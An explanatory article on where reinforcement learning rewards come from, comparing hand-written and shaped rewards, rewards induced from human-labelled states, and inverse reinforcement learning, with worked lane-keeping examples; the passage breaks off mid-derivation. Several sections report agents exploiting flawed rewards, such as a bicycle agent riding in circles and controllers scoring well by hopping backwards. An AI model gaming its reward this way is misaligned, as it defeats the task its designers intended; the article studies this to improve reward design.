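# Learning a reward function from human-labelled states, compared with inverse reinforcement learning and hand-designed reward shaping

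## What a reward function is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At every step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play backgammon, Go and video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and it defines the task. With the same car and road, an agent may learn to keep to its lane under one reward function and to go as fast as it can under another.

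An engineer can write that rule by hand, or an algorithm can infer it from recordings of an expert doing the task, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A person can also label individual moments of the task as good or bad, and a model can learn the reward from those labels. Which method works best depends a good deal on the task and the person. Comparing them requires a few formal terms.

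### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is the situation it faces, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The environment is whatever the agent cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto count the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even when the agent is a robot and the computation runs inside it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it.

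A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy from some starting state produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same reward now, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

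The value of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return to expect from that state onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity except that the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's, in every state. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy, and where it has several they share the same values, $V^*$. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. For a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the current state, it reads

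$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A state is worth the reward for being there plus the discounted worth of the best place to go next. Anyone who has $V^*$, and knows where each action leads, can therefore act optimally by looking a single step ahead; with the optimal action-values $Q^*$ even that step is unnecessary, because the best action is simply the one with the highest number. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, nearly every reinforcement learning algorithm estimates value functions of one kind or the other.

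### A road with four lanes

As a small example of the equation, suppose a car should be in lane 3 of a four-lane road, with the lanes numbered from the left. The state is the car's current lane, and the actions are left, stay and right. An action that would take the car off the road leaves it where it is. The reward for the current lane is +1 in lane 3 and −1 in any other, and the discount factor is 0.9. This example simplifies the task in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, where Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a car in the racing game *Assetto Corsa* to keep to the second lane from the right on a four-lane road.

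It is easiest to begin with lane 3. No reward is higher than +1, and a car that stays in lane 3 collects +1 at every step, so

$$V^*(3) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10.$$

In lane 2 the car collects −1 for where it is, and its best action, right, takes it to lane 3:

$$V^*(2) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.$$

Lane 4 comes out the same, with left as the best action. Lane 1 is two moves from the goal, and the best it can do is pass through lane 2:

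$$V^*(1) = -1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2.$$

The same arithmetic gives the value of every action, including the poor ones:

| Lane | Reward | $Q^*$ of left | $Q^*$ of stay | $Q^*$ of right | Value $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4.58 | 6.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | +1 | 8.2 | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 4 | −1 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 8 |

Lanes 1 and 2 have the same reward, but lane 2 has a value 1.8 higher because it is next to lane 3. The reward depends on the lane the car is in now, while the value also includes the rewards the car can get from there. Values depend on the policy as well. A car that always stays in lane 2 receives −1 at every step, so the lane's value is −10 under that policy, compared with 8 under the optimal one.

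The figures also depend on which reward the sum starts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, counts the current reward first, whereas Sutton and Barto start with the reward that arrives after the action. If that reward belongs to the lane the car moves into, lanes 2, 3 and 4 are all worth 10 and lane 1 is worth 8, but the best actions stay the same.

An agent can learn these numbers by driving, without prior knowledge of the road. In Q-learning, the family of algorithms from which Hilleli and El-Yaniv chose theirs, the agent keeps an estimate of $Q(s,a)$. After each step, it moves that estimate a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The reward function affects this procedure only through $r$, so the agent has no other information about what its designer wanted.

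### Observations, features and learning from examples

The state in the example is a lane number, which is convenient but somewhat unrealistic, since a real car senses the road through cameras. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's agent received two colour images of the game screen, taken half a second apart and shrunk to 192 by 144 pixels. Together they contain about 166,000 numbers, none of which is the lane number. This unprocessed sensor data is called the raw observation. A feature is a number that a designer or a learning method computes from the raw observation because it is relevant to the task, such as the distance to the roadside or the car's angle to the road. Given the lane number, the reward function for the four-lane road is one line of code. Nobody could write it directly in terms of pixels, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv had no access to the game's internal record of the car's position.

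Supervised learning is the usual way to get from pixels to such a number. It starts from a training set, a collection of examples that each come with the right answer, called a label. A model with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, produces an answer for each example, and a loss function measures how far off the answer is. If the loss is squared error and the label is +1, an output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 and an output of −0.5 gives a loss of 2.25. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. A flexible model can do this by memorising its examples, so researchers keep some of them out of training and check what share of those the model gets right, which is its held-out accuracy. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained on 80% of their recorded frames and held out the other 20%, and their network for recognising the correct lane reached 97% accuracy on the held-out frames.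 Held-out accuracy measures performance only on situations like those in the collection. If the car never left the road during recording, the accuracy doesn't show how well the network handles frames from the roadside, because there were none to train or test on.

### Why the reward usually has to come from a person

In a game, the reward is usually easy to define. Sutton and Barto give chess as a case where the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A video game displays its score on the screen. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* contrast this with robotics, dialogue and driving, where there is no score and engineers often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to accompany what they want. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, note that a reward is hard to define for tasks that involve interaction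 with people, several competing objectives or very many possible states. Part of the difficulty is that users often understand their own objective only implicitly, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. For example, a passenger can tell a comfortable ride from an uncomfortable one without being able to give the formula.

Proxies are risky even where the true goal is clear. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take them and still lose the game. Outside games, knowledge of what counts as success comes mostly from people. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both human-provided and AI-generated rewards, but somebody still has to describe the task to the AI model that generates them. A person can convey what counts as success by specifying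 the task, performing it or judging attempts at it.

To write a reward by hand, someone must express the task in quantities a computer can measure and decide how much each one counts. A weak chess player can specify a win, and the agent may learn to play far better than that player. A written reward is also short enough to read and change, whereas learned reward models can be resource-intensive to run and hard to correct, according to *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design. Harder tasks need longer specifications. The standard reward for a simulated walking robot combines a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Designers may add shaping terms to speed up learning, and one family of these, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Getting such a reward right typically takes expertise and repeated trials. *A Bird's-Eye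 View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts the reward code and revises it based on how the trained agent performs. Their rewards typically outdo human-written ones by a wide margin. A written reward can also fail to capture the intended task. On simulated walking and crawling tasks in the same paper, two scripted controllers scored about as well as the best trained agents by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

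Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. The algorithm assumes that the expert's behaviour is close to optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. On the four-lane road, a recording of a driver who starts in lane 1, moves right twice and then stays put fits a reward for being in lane 3. The driver never has to put the goal into words, which helps with tasks such as driving, washing dishes or ironing, where most adults are competent but few could write the rule. Unlike an agent that copies the driver's actions directly, an agent that learns the reward can work out what to do in situations the driver never met, and may do better than the driver did. However, according to the Stanford slides, an expert's body may move in ways the robot's cannot, and for some tasks nobody can provide a demonstration at all. Even a flawless recording doesn't identify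 a single reward function, because many different ones can make the same behaviour optimal.

Learning a reward from labels requires a person who can judge states. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's driving experiment, the person marks a frame +1 if the car is in lane 3 and −1 if it is not. Supervised learning then turns a finite set of these labels into a reward for unlabelled frames, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv call reward induction. They argue that the instructor need only perform the task at a very basic level, so an agent could in principle learn things its instructor cannot do. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because someone who can drive can already hold a lane at 50 km/h on a road without other cars. The general idea is still plausible, and judging seems to take little effort. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants who rated whole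 stretches of robot behaviour, rather than single states, reported a low mental workload, although their ratings varied a great deal from person to person. However, the judge must be able to see what determines success. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two researchers rated videos of trained agents. Their verdicts on whether the agent had completed the task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on simulated patient care, where success depends on quantities such as contact force that a video does not show.

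## Writing the reward by hand, and shaping it

A hand-written reward is easy to correct because it is readable code. If a car trained on it drives too close to the kerb, the engineer can look for the term responsible, change it and retrain the car without collecting any labels. The engineer can also test the reward before training by calculating its total for a few imagined drives.

Written rewards can also contain knowledge that no demonstration shows. Good drivers rarely crash, so even a thousand hours of good driving contain little evidence of how much worse a crash is than a late arrival. An engineer who knows what accident rate is acceptable can calculate a crash penalty to match. By contrast, learning a reward from demonstrations or preferences takes a lot of expert data, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RF-Agent*.

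Engineers often call writing a reward by hand "reward shaping", but the term has two meanings. In the narrower one, the task already has a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and the designer adds terms to help the agent learn. These help because an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach a distant goal, and until it does, the original reward gives it nothing to learn from. In the broader meaning, shaping is the design of the entire reward, for instance by choosing weights for speed, comfort and distance from other cars, with no separate task reward. Only in the narrower sense can shaping be proved to leave the task unchanged, because the proof needs a separate reward that defines the task.

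### Bonuses that leave the optimal policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra terms are safe to add. The designer chooses a potential, which is a function $\Phi$ that gives a number to every state. For each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward $R$:

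$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that $R + F$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The quickest way to see why is to add up the bonuses along the agent's path. If it passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

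The potential of each state in the middle of the path appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The value of a state under any policy therefore changes from $V^{\pi}(s)$ to $V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$. From a given state, every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, adds that the bonus preserves near-optimal policies. This matters because trained agents seldom reach the optimum.

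But many tasks do end, and then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can finish at a worthless goal, with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or at a good one, with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, so with shaping the worthless goal brings $1000\gamma$ and the good one $100 + 10\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does better by going to the worthless goal. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends fixes this, as long as it is also done when the experimenter cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. A state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that only pass through it.

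Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: the potential form is necessary if the designer wants a guarantee without knowing anything more about the environment. For any other bonus, some combination of transition probabilities and original reward leads the agent to a suboptimal policy. The bonus may still be harmless on a particular task. For example, an extra 0.1 for being in lane 3 of the four-lane road doesn't have the potential form, yet the car should still drive to lane 3 and stay there. The same bonus would lead the car to the wrong lane if lane 2 had a reward of 1.05 and lane 3 a reward of 1. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state explicitly that the converse holds if the transition probabilities can be anything. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising, for each task, the full set of changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies.

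### Shaping the four-lane road

On the four-lane road, the optimal values were 6.2, 8, 10 and 8 for lanes 1 to 4. Suppose the designer uses these values as the potential. Staying in lane 2 then earns the lane's own reward of −1 plus a bonus of $0.9 \times 8 - 8 = -0.8$, which makes −1.8. Moving from lane 2 to lane 1 earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.2 - 8 = -3.42$, and moving from lane 2 to lane 3 earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 8 = 0$. The other lanes work the same way:

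| Lane | Shaped reward for left | For stay | For right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.42 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The best action in every lane earns exactly 0, and every other action earns less, so the car no longer needs to look beyond the immediate reward to choose the best action. Each entry equals $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is how much the car gives up by taking that action and driving optimally afterwards. The totals also agree with the theorem. Staying in lane 2 forever had a value of −10 before shaping and now has a value of $-1.8/(1-0.9) = -18$, which is lower by 8, the potential of lane 2.

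Anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so the designer has to guess them. Klassen describes a test that Ng and colleagues ran on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. As the potential, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the reward still to come. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) suggest minus the angle between the pole and the upright for a cart that has to balance a pole. The potential can be any function of the state, including a learned score of how far the task has progressed.

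A poor guess can slow learning down, but the optimal policies stay the same. Suay and colleagues relied on this when they used inverse reinforcement learning to get a potential from human demonstrations, some of them far from optimal. In a maze, the agent with this potential averaged a reward of −7,973 in its first episode, worse than an ordinary learner's −3,730. Over the whole run it did much better, with a total of −93,592 compared with −151,526. By the last episode, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

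Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this pattern. It shows that an agent learning with a potential makes the same updates as an agent that learns without one but starts with the potential added to its action-value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a set of first guesses, which the agent's experience then corrects.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

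Other bonuses can change what the agent ought to do. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, according to the account Klassen quotes, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

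The four-lane road shows how large such a bonus has to be before it does harm. Suppose the car gets an extra $b$ whenever it moves towards lane 3 and nothing for moving away. Staying in lane 3 is still worth 10. A car that swerves from lane 3 into lane 2 and back, over and over, collects 1 in lane 3 and $-1 + b$ in lane 2. Since each round trip takes two steps, its total is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9\,(b - 1)}{1 - 0.9^2}.$$

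This exceeds 10 once $b$ is greater than 2. With $b = 3$ it comes to about 14.7, so an agent that learns well will weave between lanes forever. A designer who tested only a small bonus wouldn't see the problem. Basing the bonus on a potential removes this gain, because leaving a high-potential state subtracts as much reward as reaching it added. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero.

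### How experts write rewards

Experienced researchers often add bonuses without this protection. About twenty years after the theorem was published, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They judged that 13 included shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The behaviour these terms encourage usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the 10 papers they examined in more detail, typically by corresponding with the authors, eight clearly used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the optimal policies stayed the same.

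Knox and colleagues then compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the papers gave enough information to calculate the total reward for each drive. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before its reward function made it better to stay parked. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −900. Nine successful trips make up for one crash, so driving is worthwhile if the car covers more than 95 km per collision. Raising that threshold to 100,000 km would require a crash penalty of about a million points. They compared the thresholds of the nine published reward functions with a rough estimate of the collision rate for a legally drunk American driver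 aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, driving would be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

This comparison is somewhat harsh. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training. If a car still drives badly, a very large crash penalty can also teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. Still, nobody should deploy a car trained on a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues also needed only arithmetic to find these flaws. The same check on a reward model that takes in camera images would require footage of a crash, real or simulated.

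For eight of the papers, researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had used trial and error: they wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the results and adjusted the terms. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the same habit in a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way. The paper then examines the effects in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

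Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again, the two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Rankings also differed greatly between learning algorithms, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25 on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. One reward function led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore work well only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it.

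In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to design a reward for the same task and choose an algorithm. A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added shaping. The final reward functions of 53% of participants failed to encode the task, because for some positions of the food and water the optimal policy scored worse than the simple reward's. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and chose one that was valid for at least the easy layouts, 15 had written another that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

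The main cause of the invalid rewards was that people scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. In the interviews, 83% described working this way. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand by the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at nearly every step without the risk of walking to the food. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The study covers a single toy task, and professional engineers with more time might do better. But if trained people make this mistake with four numbers, it is probably common in rewards with a dozen terms, and a person who labels states one at a time could easily make it too.

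### Reward code written by language models

A language model can take over much of the trial and error. In Eureka (2023), the best-known early system, the model receives the environment's source code and writes a batch of candidate reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate, summarises the results in words and passes the summary back to the model, which writes an improved batch. According to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), Eureka's rewards outperformed human-designed ones on 24 of 29 tasks, and the system found a reward for spinning a pen in a simulated hand, a task that had been intractable with manual design. Text2Reward, a related system, starts from a plain-language description of the goal and lets a person comment on failures.

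More recent work tries to make the search less wasteful. Eureka builds each batch of candidates on the best one from the previous batch, so good ideas in weaker candidates get lost. Gao and colleagues instead store every candidate in a tree, with its reasoning, score and training record. Their system explores both branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. It also prompts the model for particular kinds of revision, such as changing the weights, combining terms from several strong candidates or writing something unlike anything in the tree. Early candidates are hard to compare because they often score close to zero, so the model also estimates how likely each one is to produce an expert-level agent. On 17 simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, they report better results than earlier systems of this kind.

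Each candidate reward still requires a training run. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Eureka for redundant iterations that add to these runs. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to writing one reward for the whole task, which tends to make the code complex and require human feedback or a long search. Its method splits the task into short subtasks and provides simpler guidance for each.

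These systems automate the search for a reward, but a person still has to write the metric that defines success. In Gao and colleagues' formulation, the search looks for the reward code that gives the highest score on this metric after a fixed learning algorithm has trained for a fixed number of steps. The metric is easier to write than a full reward because it can be as sparse as a success rate, but any loophole in it, like the ones that let hopping and rocking score well in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, carries over to the search. The search also tunes the reward to one learning algorithm, the setting in which Booth and colleagues found overfitting, so it would be wise to test the reward again before using it with another algorithm.

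The code also needs inputs, and *MLREF* (2026), another system for reward design, instructs its language model to use variables from the environment. A simulator can supply the exact position of every object, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that in the real world such variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. They conclude that reward programs are most practical in simulators and in settings fitted with sensors.

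## Inferring the reward from expert behaviour

Writing a reward by hand requires putting a number on every trade-off, which even people who handle those trade-offs well often can't do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver keeps a safe distance from other cars, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could write down how much each of these things counts. Yet a good driver weighs speed against safety in every decision to overtake or hang back, so a recording of their driving contains information about those weights.

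A learned reward also transfers to new conditions better than a copied policy does. On ice, a driver brakes earlier and steers more gently, but the aims of the trip are the same, so an agent that has the reward can retrain for ice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a learned reward remains useful to a second agent that differs mildly from the first, such as one whose task has additional states.

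Some researchers want the reward for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and health researchers who want to measure how physicians weigh the risks and benefits of a treatment.

### Rewards that make the expert's policy optimal

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) followed with three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, and the algorithm has the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. Write $a_1$ for the expert's action, whichever it is in a given state, and $P_{a_1}$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. If the vector $R$ lists the reward of each state, the expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma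 P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action $a$ leads, on average, to a more valuable next state, so that $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$. Putting the two together gives the condition on the reward, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives in the same way:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

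On the four-lane road, suppose the expert always heads for lane 3 and stays there. The condition then comes down to three inequalities:

$$R(3) \ge R(2), \qquad R(3) \ge R(4), \qquad R(1) \le 0.1\,R(2) + 0.9\,R(3).$$

The original reward, +1 in lane 3 and −1 elsewhere, satisfies all three. So does a reward of zero everywhere, under which every way of driving is equally good.

Ng and Russell therefore need a rule for choosing among the solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the two heuristics they chose. The first is to maximise the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best action, summed over all states. This requires a cap on the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin. The second is to prefer small rewards by subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values, which tends to leave most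 states with zero reward. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, can handle both.

With rewards between −1 and +1 and no penalty, the reward with the widest margin on the four-lane road is −1, −1, +1, −1, which matches the original. The match is partly luck, because the original reward used only the two extreme values. With $\lambda = 2$, the solution changes to 1 in lane 3 and 0 in the others.

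Realistic tasks have too many states to list, and the expert's full policy is rarely available. Ng and Russell handle such tasks by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and working from recorded trajectories. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does better than a collection of other policies, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds it to the collection and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this original version as not very practical, but an important first step.

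### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop and gave it a guarantee. They assume that the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. For any policy $\pi$, they add up the features along the way, with discounting:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

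The policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Behaviour affects the return only through these discounted counts, so an agent with the same counts as the expert earns the same return under any weights, including the unknown true ones. If the agent's counts only approximately match the expert's counts $\mu_E$, to within a distance $\varepsilon$, and $w$ has length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

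On the four-lane road, let there be one feature per lane, equal to 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise. An expert who starts in lane 1 spends one step there, one step in lane 2 and every later step in lane 3. The discounted counts are

$$\mu_E = (1,\; 0.9,\; 8.1,\; 0),$$

where 8.1 is the sum $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots$. Under the original reward, these counts give $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$, the optimal value of lane 1. A car that starts in lane 1 and never steers has counts of $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ and a return of −10.

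The algorithm needs the expert's counts but not the original reward. It proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and work out its counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, work out its counts and return to step 2.

In a simpler version, which Abbeel and Ng call the projection method, the first set of weights is just the expert's counts minus those of the starting policy. If the starting policy is the car that never steers, the weights are

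$$w^{(1)} = (1,\; 0.9,\; 8.1,\; 0) - (10,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0) = (-9,\; 0.9,\; 8.1,\; 0).$$

Lane 1 gets a large negative weight because the passive car spends far more time there than the expert. Lane 4 gets no weight because neither car goes there. A car trained on these weights moves right twice and then stays in lane 3, so its counts equal the expert's and the algorithm stops after one round of training.

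The learned reward still differs from the original, which gave lanes 1, 2 and 4 the same −1. Lane 2 now has a positive weight only because the expert passed through it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, and that their guarantee covers only the agent's performance.

In larger tasks, it can take many rounds to match the counts, and the algorithm returns a whole collection of policies. A designer can test them and choose one. Alternatively, the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average counts close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

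$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}.$$

They also prove how many demonstrations are enough for the agent's return to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\right)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For the four-lane road, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,060 drives in the worst case. An expert who always drives the same way from lane 1 would need to drive only once. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's agent approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than agents that copied actions needed. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so if the expert is mediocre, the agent is guaranteed only mediocre performance.

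Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a driving simulator, on a motorway where the agent's car moved faster than all the others. One of the two demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including some that would be undesirable on a real road. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style, then picked a policy by looking at the results. The table gives the collision counts for each demonstration and learned policy, and the weight on collisions in the learned reward.

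| Style | Collisions, demonstration | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignore all cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 |

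In the last two rows, both demonstrations had the same collision count, but one driver was aiming at cars and the other only wanted the middle lane. The weight on collisions is more than ten times as large for the driver who aimed at cars, while the middle-lane driver's reward has a weight of 0.8126 on the middle lane. The theory doesn't guarantee such sensible weights, though, and the experiment had no true reward to score the policies against, so Abbeel and Ng could report only that each policy looked like the style it was supposed to reproduce.

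### Making better routes more likely

Feature matching leaves some choices open, because many policies can have the same counts. It is also awkward when the expert makes mistakes, as real drivers do, since the agent may then have to mix several policies to match the counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by assigning a probability to every path the expert might take. Among all the probability distributions that match the expert's counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is then

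$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the path, $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. A poor choice by the expert is therefore improbable but not impossible.

To learn the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is the expert's average counts $\tilde f$ minus the counts the model expects:

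$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_\zeta.$$

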